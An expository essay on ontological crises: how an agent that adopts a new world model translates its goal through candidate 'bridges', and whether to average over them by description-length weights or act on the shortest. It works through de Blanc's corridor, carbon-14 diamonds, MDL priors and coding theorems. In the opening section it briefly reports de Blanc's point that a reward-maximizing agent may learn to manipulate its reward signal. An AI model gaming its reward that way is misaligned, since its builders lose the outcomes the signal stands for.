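# Averaging over candidate bridges between world models, or acting on the shortest one

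## What is a bridge between two world models, and why can there be several?

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal. It uses a world model, which describes the states the world can be in, how each action changes the state, and what the agent will observe in each state. A utility function expresses the goal by assigning a number to every state of the model, with higher numbers for better states. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each state. When the agent replaces its model with a better one, the utility function still assigns numbers to the old model's states, but the agent no longer believes that the world consists of those states. It then needs a bridge, a rule that translates states of the new model into states of the old one. Often several bridges fit,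 and the agent must either average over them or act on the shortest.

### Why a goal does not carry over by itself

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this predicament an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean a world model. He imagined an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. For that agent, temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so its utility function takes facts about atoms as input. A quantum model may not list atoms among its basic objects, in which case the function gives no values at all for quantum states.

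Leaving the goal untranslated is risky. Suppose the agent gives every state of the new model the same utility. Then all its actions have the same expected utility if the new model is right, so any belief it still has in the old model, however faint, determines every choice.

An agent can avoid the crisis if its goal concerns only its own inputs. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, maximizes a reward signal it receives as input, and the set of possible input sequences stays the same whichever model the agent adopts. De Blanc rejected this solution. He argued that an agent's builders care about changes in the environment, and that the agent may learn to manipulate the reward signal, which is only a proxy for those changes.

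His own proposal was to translate the utility function. If U is the original utility function and the bridge φ is a function from states of the new model to states of the old, then the translated utility of a new state s is U(φ(s)), the original utility of the old state that φ assigns to s. The bridge runs from new to old, the reverse of the order in which the agent acquired the models, because the new states lack utilities. A bridge may also be probabilistic, in which case φ(s) is a probability distribution over old states and the translated utility of s is the average of U under that distribution.

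A deterministic bridge cannot add distinctions that the old model lacked. If a line of ten positions turns out to have a hundred, a bridge might send each block of ten new positions to one old position. Every position in a block then gets the same translated utility, so an agent that wanted to reach the far end has no reason to move within the last block. A probabilistic bridge can give positions within a block different values. Bridges can also connect features instead of whole states. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, studied linear maps from one model's features to the features a human evaluator thinks in, and required the maps to agree with the evaluator's beliefs about what she observes.

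### De Blanc's corridor

De Blanc tested his method on a very small world. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. The agent wants to be at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five positions.

To choose a bridge, he asked that each model be able to simulate the other. This takes a second map, from old states to new ones, which he wrote φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse of φ. Given a state of the new model and an action, the agent can predict the outcome directly, or it can translate the state into the old model with φ, predict the effect of the action there, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The two predictions should agree as closely as possible. The same should hold when the agent starts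 in the old model and goes through the new one. A new state and its translation should also lead the agent to expect the same sensor readings.

For the size of a mismatch he used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution, Q, stands in for another, P. Its formula is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)],

with the sum running over all outcomes x. The result is a number of bits: the average extra length per observation that someone pays for encoding data from P with a code designed for Q. If P is a fair coin and Q gives heads a probability of one quarter, the divergence is about 0.21 bits. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is infinite when Q rules out something that P allows.

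The measure is also lopsided. With the coins in exchanged roles the divergence is about 0.19 bits. In an online discussion of the paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why anyone should choose a measure with this property, and complained that the paper did not explain it. De Blanc did at least fix the roles: each model's own matrices of transitions and observations count as the true distribution P, and the predictions that pass through a bridge count as the approximation Q. His criterion adds up the divergences for all actions, all starting states and both directions, together with those for the sensor readings, and selects the pair of maps with the smallest total. (The printed formula has an extra factor in its sensor terms, which makes the matrix dimensions clash. His prose describes the comparison correctly.)

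He searched for the best pair by hill-climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making small changes that lower the total until none does. The search found several local optima, pairs of maps that no small change improves even though a better pair may exist elsewhere. The best of ten runs gave this bridge:

| Position in the new model | Translation into the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
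| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The translated utility is 1 at the new right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect. De Blanc mentioned a more strained reading, in which the agent should stop one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than it had thought. His criterion excludes the bridge this reading needs. That bridge would translate the fourth new position, where the agent sees neither end, into an old position where it sees the right end, which would make the divergence infinite.

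The split in the middle also follows from the criterion, though the paper does not explain how. If the bridge sent the middle position to old position 2 with certainty, a step left in the old model would lead to the left end, which φ⁻¹ translates into the new left end. But in the new model, a step left from the middle leads to position 2. Going through the old model would therefore give the true outcome a probability of zero, making the penalty infinite. Sending the middle to old position 3 has the same effect for steps to the right. With the split, a step in either direction has about a 36 per cent chance of being predicted correctly, and the penalty is roughly 1.5 bits. The search produced the split as a single probabilistic bridge, though one could also read it as a mixture of two simpler bridges.

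The split makes no difference to an agent that wants to be at the right end. If the agent wanted to stand at old position 3 instead, the translated utility would be 1 at the fourth new position and 0.496 at the middle one, so the translated goal would depend on the numbers in the bridge.

De Blanc remarked that a round trip from one model to the other and back nearly restores the starting point. This holds well for trips that start in the old model, where every position returns to itself with a probability of at least 0.85. Trips that start in the new model are less accurate, and some loss is unavoidable because the new model has five positions and the old one has four. The new model's middle position returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to end up at either of its neighbours.

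He called the method ad hoc, defined it only for models with finitely many states, and noted that it is not computationally tractable for large ones. Another reader in the online discussion thought it was premature to look for specific algorithms, because choosing an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems. Other cases support that worry, but the corridor does not, because its sensors nearly determine the answer.

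### When the fit leaves the choice open

A standard thought experiment in AI alignment involves an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. In its old model of the world, atoms are the smallest things there are, carbon is one of several kinds of atom, and diamond consists of carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. Then the agent discovers nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, none of which is labeled "carbon".

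One natural bridge, the proton bridge, translates every nucleus with six protons, along with its electrons, into a carbon atom. This includes carbon-14, which has eight neutrons where ordinary carbon has six. A narrower bridge also requires six neutrons, so it translates carbon-14 into some unnamed kind of atom that forms the same bonds. If the old model allows such a kind of atom, both bridges preserve all of the model's predictions about bonding. But they differ on the goal, since a crystal of pure carbon-14 is diamond under the proton bridge and worthless under the narrower one.

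Chemists faced a similar question about a century ago. In John Dalton's chemistry, the atoms of an element were alike in every respect, including weight and chemical behaviour. Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms* recounts how Frederick Soddy concluded that several substances with different atomic weights and radioactive properties were chemically the same element, and named them isotopes. Chemists then chose to define an element by its number of protons rather than by its weight.

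Experimental results influenced that decision, and they could influence the agent's. *Challenges for the periodic systems of elements* (2019) points out that isotopes do not always have the same chemistry, so an old model that was precise enough about reactions would fit one bridge slightly better than the other. But such evidence shows how well each bridge preserves the old model's predictions, not whether the people who set the goal would want carbon-14 diamonds. Someone who wanted a hard abrasive might accept them, while a jeweller would probably refuse a radioactive stone. A utility function makes no predictions, so no observation can directly contradict a translation of it.

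Even the slight help that chemistry gives disappears if we change the corridor so that the sensor shows only "at an end" or "not at an end" and the agent can only stay put or step in a random direction. The old corridor is then its own mirror image, so reversing the old positions that any bridge assigns gives another bridge that fits exactly as well. One of the two sends the agent to the right end of the new corridor and the other to the left end, and no further observation can separate them. Requiring an exact fit does not help. An exact-fitting bridge preserves every prediction, so no observation counts against it, and two such bridges can still translate the same goal differently.

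Two models can make identical predictions and still have quite different internal structures, a difficulty that philosophers associate with W. V. Quine, as Wentworth and Lorell (2025) note in *Natural Latents*. They study when translation is nonetheless guaranteed. Two agents, Alice and Bob, agree on the probabilities of everything they observe, and they divide the observations into two parts. Each also uses hidden variables, called latents, to explain why the parts are correlated. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, exactly when hers meets two conditions. It must account for all the correlation between the parts, and she must be able to work out its value from either part alone. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. The second condition is necessary because Bob could use either part of the observations as his latent, since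 each trivially accounts for the correlation. Alice's latent would then be a function of his only if she could work it out from that part.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Every large chunk of the gas has the same temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk carry no information about the details of another. So the goal in de Blanc's opening example, maintaining a temperature, is about as safe as a goal can be, at least near equilibrium. In the exact case, the result also limits the number of bridges. If Alice can read the value of her concept from the observations, two bridges that assign it different values cannot both agree with what she sees. Wentworth and Lorell add some everyday evidence that concepts tend to converge, such as the fact that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. But exact natural latents do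 not always exist, and the interesting ones are usually approximate. "Carbon" is presumably an approximate one. It is clear how to apply the concept to almost every sample an agent has met, but not to unusual cases such as a crystal of carbon-14, which a diamond-maker might go on to produce in bulk.

### Description length and the preference for short bridges

When fit does not single out one bridge, the usual next criterion is brevity. The description length of a bridge, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest prefix-free program that computes the bridge when given both models as input. Because the program already has the models, K counts only the bits needed to specify the translation between them.

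A code is prefix-free when no codeword is the beginning of another. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, the statistician Peter Grünwald gives the example of coding a, b and c as 0, 10 and 11. The string 01011 can then be read only as a, b, c. If c were coded as 01 instead, the code would not be prefix-free, because 01 begins with the codeword for a. A prefix-free code can have only a few short codewords, since each one rules out every longer codeword that begins with it. The Kraft inequality says that the sum of 2^(−L) over the lengths L of all the codewords cannot exceed 1. In Grünwald's example, the sum is ½ + ¼ + ¼, which equals 1. Numbers that add up to at most 1 can serve as probabilities, and *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) states both that code lengths define weights of 2^(−L) and that any probability distribution gives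 valid code lengths after rounding up to whole bits.

In the corridor, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 deterministic bridges from five positions to four, so a code that gives them all the same length needs 10 bits for each. Suppose instead that a first bit of 0 means "keep the positions in order and merge two neighbours", with two more bits to specify which of the four neighbouring pairs to merge, and a first bit of 1 means that an arbitrary bridge follows in the 10-bit code. An orderly bridge then takes 3 bits and a scrambled one takes 11. Since each extra bit halves a bridge's weight, the orderly bridge gets 256 times the weight of the scrambled one. The code still doesn't favour merging the middle position with its left neighbour over merging it with its right, because both bridges take 3 bits.

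The preference for short descriptions comes from the theory of learning from data. In the early version of the minimum description length (MDL) principle, as Grünwald presents it, the best hypothesis H for data D has the smallest sum L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the length of the data when encoded using H. For example, a polynomial of high degree can pass through every point on a graph, but it takes many bits to write down. A straight line takes few bits but leaves large errors to encode. A polynomial of intermediate degree usually gives the smallest sum. For a bridge, K takes the place of L(H), and the misfit between the models' predictions takes the place of L(D|H). Both are in bits, so they can be added.

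The method has two difficulties. First, program length depends on the programming language. Grünwald cites the invariance theorem, by which a change of language alters the shortest length by no more than a constant, but he warns that on small samples the choice of hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of syntax. A bridge is small, so the warning applies fairly strongly. The narrow carbon bridge is normally longer than the proton bridge because it needs an extra instruction to count neutrons, but it could be shorter in a language that had a single word for carbon-12 and none for carbon in general. Second, no program can find the shortest description in every case, so in practice K is an estimate made with some restricted code.

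The other difficulty is justifying the choice of the shorter bridge. Grünwald defends MDL as a strategy and denies that it rests on a belief that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. He argues that simple hypotheses predict new data better when samples are small, and that the method moves to more complex ones as data accumulate. That defence does not cover two bridges that fit equally well, because they make the same predictions and no later data will shift the choice from the shorter to the longer. Someone who still prefers the shorter bridge needs another reason, such as that whoever stated the goal probably had the simpler translation in mind.

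An agent can use description length in two ways. Under the mixture rule, it chooses the action with the highest expected utility, averaged over all bridges by posterior weight. A bridge's posterior weight is 2^(−K) times a term for fit, divided by the sum of these products over all bridges. Under the shortest-bridge rule, the agent chooses the bridge with the smallest total of description length and misfit, and acts as if that bridge were correct.

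## How are candidate bridges weighted by description length?

Both rules use the same weights, which fall as a bridge gets longer and as its fit gets worse. The effect of length comes from coding theory, while the effect of fit depends on a number that the agent or its designers must choose.

### From code lengths to a prior

The programs that compute bridges are prefix-free, so by the Kraft inequality the values of 2^(−K) add up to at most 1, and the agent can use them as prior weights. If the total is less than 1, the agent can divide each value by the total, which leaves their ratios unchanged.

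Without the prefix-free condition, the weights would have an infinite sum. If every string of bits counted as a program, there would be 2^L programs of length L, each with weight 2^(−L), so each length would contribute 1. *Inductive Reasoning and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Li and Vitanyi, 1992) recounts that Ray Solomonoff met this problem when he first proposed such weights around 1960. He worked around it with normalizing terms, and Leonid Levin later found a definition that did not need them. The paper also interprets 2^(−K) as the chance that fair coin tosses, fed to a computer as bits, spell out a particular program of K bits.

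The Kraft inequality shows that 2^(−K) is a permissible prior, but not that it is the right one. *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* (Poland and Hutter) notes that codes and probabilities are interchangeable. Choosing a code therefore means choosing a prior. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) calls weights proportional to 2^(−K) a natural choice but does not justify them further.

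Harold Jeffreys had used a similar prior for scientific laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*, he gave a law the probability 2^(−k), where k is the sum of the order of its differential equation, its degree and the absolute values of its coefficients. Karl Popper objected that this prior contradicts the axioms of probability when applied to families of laws. Every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term has the coefficient zero, so the family of lines cannot be more probable than the family of parabolas. The objection does not apply to bridges as long as each weight belongs to a single function, because no function includes another. It would apply if the agent gave one weight to "bridges that count protons" and a smaller one to "bridges that count protons and perhaps neutrons".

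Li and Vitanyi trace the two ways of treating surviving hypotheses to much older advice. Epicurus recommended keeping every explanation that agrees with the phenomena. His follower Lucretius compared this to seeing a corpse from far away and listing every possible cause of death, although only one is the actual cause. Ockham's razor is the advice to keep the simplest explanation. Solomonoff's prior combines the two by keeping every hypothesis but giving the simple ones more weight. The mixture rule makes the same compromise, while the shortest-bridge rule is closer to Ockham's razor alone.

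### Adding the misfit

Let D be the misfit of a bridge φ in bits per observation, that is, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the new model's predictions p(x) to the predictions q(x) that the old model makes through the bridge. Suppose the agent has n independent observations whose frequencies match the new model, so that each outcome x occurs about n·p(x) times. The old model, working through the bridge, gives the whole series a probability of about

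∏ q(x)^(n·p(x)) = 2^(−n(H + D)).

Here H is the entropy of the new model's predictions, the number of bits per observation that even a perfect code would need. It is the same for every bridge, so it cancels in any comparison between them. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data and divides by the total, which gives the posterior weight

w(φ) = 2^(−(K + nD)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of 2^(−(K + nD)) over all bridges. Poland and Hutter state the same form for independent draws from a finite set of symbols, with natural logarithms and the observed frequencies in place of p.

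Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−log₂ w(φ) = K + nD + log₂ Z.

Since Z is the same for all bridges, the bridge with the smallest K + nD has the largest posterior weight. K + nD plus the nH bits that every bridge needs is the length of a two-part code, which first names a bridge and then uses it to encode the data. The shortest-bridge rule is therefore the same as maximum a posteriori selection, which acts on the single most probable hypothesis. An agent can compute one posterior and use it either to average over bridges or to act on the shortest one.

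Poland and Hutter add that information theorists would hesitate to call this MDL in the strict sense, partly because the two-part code is wasteful. Once the receiver knows from the first part which hypothesis is best for the data, it can exclude all data for which another hypothesis would have been best, so the second part could be shorter. Normalized maximum likelihood, a later one-part code, avoids this waste.

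For an exact-fitting bridge D is zero, so K + nD doesn't depend on n, and the relative weight of two such bridges is the ratio of their priors at every n. As n grows, bridges with some misfit lose their share, leaving the prior restricted to the exact-fitting bridges and rescaled to sum to 1. Li and Vitanyi describe the same pattern for hypotheses that either entail the data or contradict them, where Bayes' rule only removes those the data contradict. Suppose both carbon bridges from the diamond example fit exactly, and the extra instruction to count neutrons takes 6 bits. The proton bridge then has 64 times the weight of the narrower one, about 98.5 per cent against 1.5 per cent, and later evidence will not change those figures.

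### How heavily should fit count?

In ordinary statistics, n is the number of actual observations. When translating between models, the agent can draw as many simulated observations from the new model as it likes, and drawing more raises n without adding information about the world. So n is a setting that determines how many bits of description length a given improvement in fit is worth.

Suppose the only candidates are bridge P, with K = 10 and D = 0.3, and bridge Q, which is longer but fits better, with K = 14 and D = 0.1. Their weights are as follows.

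| n | K + nD for bridge P | K + nD for bridge Q | Weight of P | Weight of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 13 | 15 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 16 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 22 | 18 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

Bridge P outweighs Q by 4 to 1 at n = 10, the two tie at n = 20, and Q outweighs P by 16 to 1 at n = 40. The tie occurs where n equals the extra length divided by the saving in misfit, 4/0.2 = 20. At n = 0 the agent ignores fit. As n grows without limit, it uses length only to choose between bridges that fit equally well. De Blanc's criterion for the corridor corresponds to this second extreme because it minimized only misfit.

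Statisticians disagree about how much fit to give up for simplicity, even when they have real data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two popular formulas, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria. The Bayesian penalty for each extra parameter is the Akaike penalty multiplied by half the natural logarithm of the sample size, so it is about 3.5 times as large with a thousand data points. Some philosophers answer that the formulas serve different aims, predictive accuracy for the Akaike criterion and probable truth for the Bayesian one. Thomas Kuhn thought the weight a scientist gives to simplicity is a matter of taste.

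The closest general theory for bridges comes from Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*. They update beliefs about a quantity, such as the median of a population, without a probability model of the data, using a loss function that measures how badly each value of the quantity fits the data. Their posterior is proportional to the prior times exp(−w × loss), where w is a positive number. This posterior minimizes the expected loss plus a penalty for departing from the prior. They prove that the penalty must be the Kullback-Leibler divergence if updating on two pieces of data in turn is to give the same result as updating on both together. With misfit as the loss, their formula gives the posterior for bridges, and w is n times a constant that converts bits to natural logarithms.

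Their framework also covers information that cannot be treated as a random draw, such as an expert's remark that a quantity is close to zero. A bridge's misfit is similar, since the agent can calculate it from the two models without observing anything.

Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways to set w and do not insist on any of them. One is to decide how far the odds between two candidates should move in a single case. This determines w because, in their formula, the log odds shift by w times the difference in loss. A designer who thinks that saving 0.2 bits of misfit should exactly offset 4 bits of extra length has chosen n = 20.

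Another of their methods treats the prior and the data as two pieces of information and sets w so that both have the same expected loss at the outset. Applied to P and Q alone, it gives a very different answer. The prior weights of P and Q are 16/17 and 1/17. Q is 4 bits longer than P, so the average excess length under the prior is 4/17. P's misfit is 0.2 higher than Q's, so the average excess misfit is 3.2/17. The ratio of the two averages is n = 1.25, and at that value P still leads by about 13 to 1. Bissiri and colleagues advise against the method when the prior is flat. With two bridges of equal length, for example, it would set n to zero, and the agent would ignore fit even though length could not distinguish the bridges.

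### Are the weights beliefs?

Bissiri and colleagues regard their posterior as a genuine statement of belief. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) concludes that anyone who updates this way must be willing to offer bets at the resulting odds. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian*, reject this reading for most loss functions. They prove that such a posterior is an ordinary Bayesian one only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends on the data alone. In every other case they call it a decision posterior, a rule for choosing at random among options, and they hold that probability theory does not determine the scale of the loss.

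Suppose someone comparing two hypotheses about a coin counts every toss twice, which squares the probability of each outcome. For a fair coin, the squares are ¼ and ¼, which add up to 0.5. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, they are 0.81 and 0.01, which add up to 0.82. Dividing all the squares by one common factor cannot make both sums equal 1, so the squared numbers are not the probabilities that any pair of hypotheses gives to a toss. An agent makes the same mistake with its bridges if it sets n to twice the number of its real observations.

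The dispute matters because the mixture rule is an expected-utility calculation only if the weights are probabilities of something. If they are not, and the agent only wants to divide a total weight of 1 among the bridges to make the average of K + nD as small as possible, it should follow the shortest-bridge rule and give all the weight to the bridge with the smallest total. The criterion of Bissiri and colleagues, rewritten in bits, subtracts the entropy of the weights from that average. Entropy is larger the more evenly the weights are spread, and the posterior weights minimize the resulting score. When P and Q tie at n = 20, each has a total of 16, so every division has an average of 16. An equal division has an entropy of 1 bit, which lowers the score to 15.

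McAlinn and Takanashi make this point more generally. Under ordinary expected utility, the best randomized rule puts all the probability on one option, so a spread-out posterior needs a further preference. They derive the entropy term by requiring that independent subproblems have independent solutions. Someone could accept that requirement for bridges, but the agent would then draw one bridge at random from the decision posterior and act on it. Their argument gives no reason to average the utilities across bridges instead.

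A defender of the mixture rule should therefore say what the weights are beliefs about. The obvious answer is that each weight is a degree of belief that the people who stated the goal would endorse that bridge. Length and misfit are then evidence about whether those people would endorse it, and n reflects how reliably a good fit indicates their approval. Designers could in principle estimate n from earlier translations that people had checked, but they could not get it from a formula for code length.

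### When no bridge is right

The old model often rests on assumptions that the new one contradicts, so no bridge fits exactly. Statisticians call a set of hypotheses misspecified when none of them is true. Grünwald and Langford prove in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that Bayesian averaging, maximum a posteriori selection and two-part MDL can all give suboptimal results in this situation, however much data they have.

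Their proof uses classifiers, functions that predict a yes-or-no label. One good classifier errs on, say, 20 per cent of all examples. The rest form an endless list of bad classifiers, which are all right on easy examples and each guess at random on hard ones. If 70 per cent of examples are hard, each bad classifier errs on 35 per cent of all examples. A sample of 1,000 examples then contains about 700 hard ones, and some bad classifier far enough down the list will have guessed them all correctly by luck. Naming that classifier takes about 700 bits, and it has no errors to correct. The good classifier takes few bits to name, but correcting its 200 errors takes about 720. The two-part code is therefore shorter with the lucky classifier, even though it will err on 35 per cent of new examples. A larger sample does not help, because the endless list will still contain a bad classifier that guesses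 all of its hard examples correctly.

Averaging does not solve the problem. When Grünwald and Langford let the bad classifiers err on slightly more than half of the hard examples, nearly all of the posterior weight goes to classifiers whose combined vote is also wrong. In the worst case they construct, the best classifier errs on 20 per cent of examples, while the methods converge to an error rate close to 36 per cent.

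The result requires an infinite list of hypotheses and a prior that declines slowly along it, so it cannot occur among the corridor's 1,024 deterministic bridges. It also requires a lucky sample, and an agent that computes D exactly from the two models' probabilities, as de Blanc did, does no sampling. The danger is greater for an agent that estimates D from simulations while it searches through longer and longer bridges for one that matches the simulations.

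Grünwald and Langford also describe a method that does find the best classifier in the long run. It adds a length penalty to each classifier's error rate. This penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so it shrinks more slowly than the two-part code's penalty per example, which is inversely proportional to the sample size itself. For bridges, the analogous precaution would be to let n grow much more slowly than the number of simulated observations.

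The shortest-bridge rule has no special protection when none of the candidate bridges is correct. Hutter criticizes the claim that MDL, unlike Bayesian inference, is safe to use when the truth is not among the hypotheses. He grants that MDL can be used then, but says it gives good results only if the truth is close to some hypothesis. For bridges, even closeness may not be enough. Grünwald and Langford point out that the distribution closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence can classify worse than the best classifier available. The misfit of a bridge is also a divergence between predictions, so the bridge with the smallest misfit may translate the goal badly.

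### Counting bridges or counting programs

The prior 2^(−K) weights each bridge only by the length of its shortest program, but many programs can compute the same bridge. For example, one might test for carbon by counting protons up from zero, and another by counting down from six. If a program's bits are chosen by coin tosses, the probability of getting a program that computes the bridge is the sum of 2^(−L) over all such programs, where L is the length of each program. This sum is called the bridge's summed weight.

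Levin's coding theorem limits how far the sum can exceed its largest term. As Li and Vitanyi state it, K(x) and −log₂ of the summed weight of x differ by at most c bits, where c is the same constant for every finite output x. For a bridge between finite models, x can be the table that lists an old state for each new one. The proof also works when the computer receives both models as input.

Half of the proof is immediate: the shortest program is one of the programs in the sum, so the sum is at least 2^(−K). For the other half, Li and Vitanyi build a special machine on which every output with a large summed weight has a short program. In outline, the machine works like this:

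1. It runs all programs in parallel and keeps a running total for each output, adding 2^(−L) whenever a program of length L halts.
2. Whenever the total for x reaches a new power of one half, the machine reserves for x a segment of the line from 0 to 1, half as long as that power. The segments for x add up to no more than its summed weight, so there is room on the line for every output.
3. The longest segment for x is at least a quarter of its summed weight. Inside it lies an interval at least a quarter as long again, made up of all the numbers whose binary digits begin in a certain way. Those first digits are the program for x.

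On this machine, the program for x is at most 4 bits longer than −log₂ of x's summed weight. A general-purpose computer can imitate the machine after reading a description of it, whose length is the same for every x. So an output with many long programs also has a fairly short one, the address of its segment.

The constant c includes the length of that description, which depends on the computer and may be large. If c were 100 bits, the theorem would allow a summed weight 2^100 times as large as its largest term. An agent choosing between bridges that differ in length by a few bits cannot neglect such a constant, although mathematicians who study very long outputs can.

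Suppose one 10-bit program computes bridge A, three 11-bit programs compute bridge B, and no other programs matter. The shortest-bridge rule selects A because the shortest program computes it. But the summed weight of A is 1/1,024 and that of B is 3/2,048, so after rescaling A has 0.4 and B has 0.6. A single program with B's summed weight would be about 9.4 bits long, only 1.6 bits shorter than B's shortest program. The coding theorem permits a gap of that size, and here it is enough to rank B above A.

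Let action a have a utility of 1 if A is correct and 0 if B is, and let action b have the opposite utilities. An agent that averages over the four programs gives a the value 0.4 and b the value 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. If it first groups the programs by the bridge they compute, it gets 0.4 and 0.6 again. In general, if V(a, φ) is the expected utility of action a when φ is correct,

Σ over programs of w(program) × V(a, its bridge) = Σ over bridges of (summed weight of φ) × V(a, φ),

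because the order of addition makes no difference. The top choice lacks this stability. Among the four programs, the one for A has the largest weight, 0.4 against 0.2 for each of the others. Among the two bridges, B has the largest.

The mixture rule has this advantage only if the agent sums over programs. With the prior 2^(−K), the agent counts only one of B's three programs, so A gets a weight of 2/3, B gets 1/3, and action a scores higher. But the number of programs may reflect only the choice of programming language. If a language has three names for one instruction, any bridge that uses the instruction once has three programs instead of one, and the extra programs hardly make the bridge a better reading of the goal.

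Bridges can also be grouped by the translated utility they produce, since bridges that assign the same utility to every state always recommend the same action. A group of slightly longer bridges might then outweigh the shortest one. *The Outlier Theorem Revisited* (2022) cites a result that limits this possibility. If a set of outputs is not "exotic", its combined weight is close to the weight of its heaviest member. Exotic sets are, roughly, those that carry a great deal of information about which programs halt. So in most cases, a group with a large combined weight also has a member with a fairly short program, but here too the gap may be as large as the few bits that decide between real candidates.

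These theorems apply to finite outputs, but a bridge between models with infinitely many states would need an infinite table. The nearest case that mathematicians have studied is a machine that writes an endless sequence, one symbol at a time. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) defines the weight of a finite string in this setting as the probability that the machine's output begins with that string when its input consists of coin tosses. Levin conjectured that the shortest program whose output begins with the string would again account for a fixed fraction of this weight, but Péter Gács disproved this in 1983. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* explains that a weaker bound still holds, in which the shortest program can be longer than the weight would imply by at most about as many bits as it takes to write down the string's complexity.

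*Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity* uses Gács's theorem to show that, for infinitely many strings, the gap is at least the logarithm of the string's length. For a string of a million symbols, a gap of that size would be about 20 bits, so the shortest program would account for only about a millionth of the total weight. The theorem is about sequences and does not directly cover bridges, but it means we can't assume in general that the shortest program carries a fixed share of the total weight when outputs can be arbitrarily long.

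## When do the two rules choose different actions?

Once the agent has posterior weights for its bridges, it must still choose an action. As before, let V(a, φ) be the expected utility of action a when bridge φ is correct. If P(s|a) is the new model's probability that a leads to state s, then

V(a, φ) = Σ P(s|a) · U(φ(s)),

where the sum runs over all states s of the new model. Under the mixture rule, the agent takes the action a that maximizes

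Σ w(φ) · V(a, φ),

where the sum runs over all bridges. Under the shortest-bridge rule, the agent first finds φ*, the bridge with the smallest K + nD, and then takes the action that maximizes V(a, φ*). It drops every other bridge before it considers any payoffs, so nothing that is at stake under those bridges can affect its choice.

### A compromise between two bridges

Suppose three bridges, A, B and C, have zero misfit and are 10, 11 and 14 bits long. Their weights are therefore in the ratio 16 : 8 : 1, which gives 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. The agent can take three actions.

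| Action | Utility if A is correct | Utility if B is correct | Utility if C is correct | Average by weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.32 |
| h | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.832 |

Under the shortest-bridge rule the agent takes a, the best action if A is correct. Under the mixture rule it takes h, a compromise that is second best under both A and B. An agent that commits to either bridge will never take h. A diamond-maker faces a similar choice if a stock of carbon-14 is slightly closer than a stock of ordinary carbon. Using the ordinary carbon takes a little more effort, but the product is diamond under both the proton bridge and the narrower one.

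If A is correct, taking h yields 0.1 less than taking a. If B is correct, taking a yields nothing, which is 0.8 less than taking h. Multiplying each loss by its bridge's weight gives 0.64 × 0.1 = 0.064 for h and 0.32 × 0.8 = 0.256 for a. The difference, 0.192, is the gap between the two averages in the table. Bridge C doesn't affect this difference because every action has the same payoff under it, but a large enough payoff for one action under C could change the mixture's choice.

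The lengths are only estimates, so it matters how each rule responds when they change. Suppose the agent finds that A really needs 12 bits. The ratio becomes 4 : 8 : 1 and the weights become about 0.31, 0.62 and 0.08. B is now the shortest bridge, so an agent using the shortest-bridge rule switches from a to b, which yields nothing if A is correct. An agent using the mixture rule stays with h, which now averages 0.77, compared with 0.62 for b.

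The mixture rule can also switch actions. In this example it chooses h when A is between 3 bits shorter and about 2.2 bits longer than B, and a or b outside that range. But at each limit the two competing actions have the same average utility, so a small error in the lengths lowers average utility only slightly. More generally, if utilities lie between 0 and 1 and a revision moves a total weight of δ from some bridges to others, no action's average utility changes by more than δ, so the action that was best before the revision is at most 2δ worse than the new best.

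The shortest-bridge rule has no such guarantee. Suppose b had a utility of only 0.5 under B. When A and B are both 11 bits long, the average utility is 0.47 for a and 0.24 for b. Changing either bridge's length by a tiny fraction of a bit could then make B the shorter bridge and halve the average utility of the agent's choice.

### What can committing to one bridge cost?

When utilities lie between 0 and 1, there is a simple limit on how much the shortest-bridge rule can lose by the mixture's measure. Let p be the weight of the chosen bridge φ*, let a* be the action that is best under φ*, and let m be the action with the highest average utility. The cost of taking a* instead of m is

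Σ w(φ) · [V(m, φ) − V(a*, φ)].

The term for φ* cannot be positive, because no action does better than a* under φ*. In the other terms, each difference in brackets is at most 1, and the weights sum to 1 − p. So the loss is at most 1 − p.

In the three-bridge example, the limit is 0.36 and the actual loss is 0.192. No smaller limit would hold in general, because the loss is almost 1 − p when a* yields 1 under φ* and 0 under every other bridge, while m yields just under 1 under all of them.

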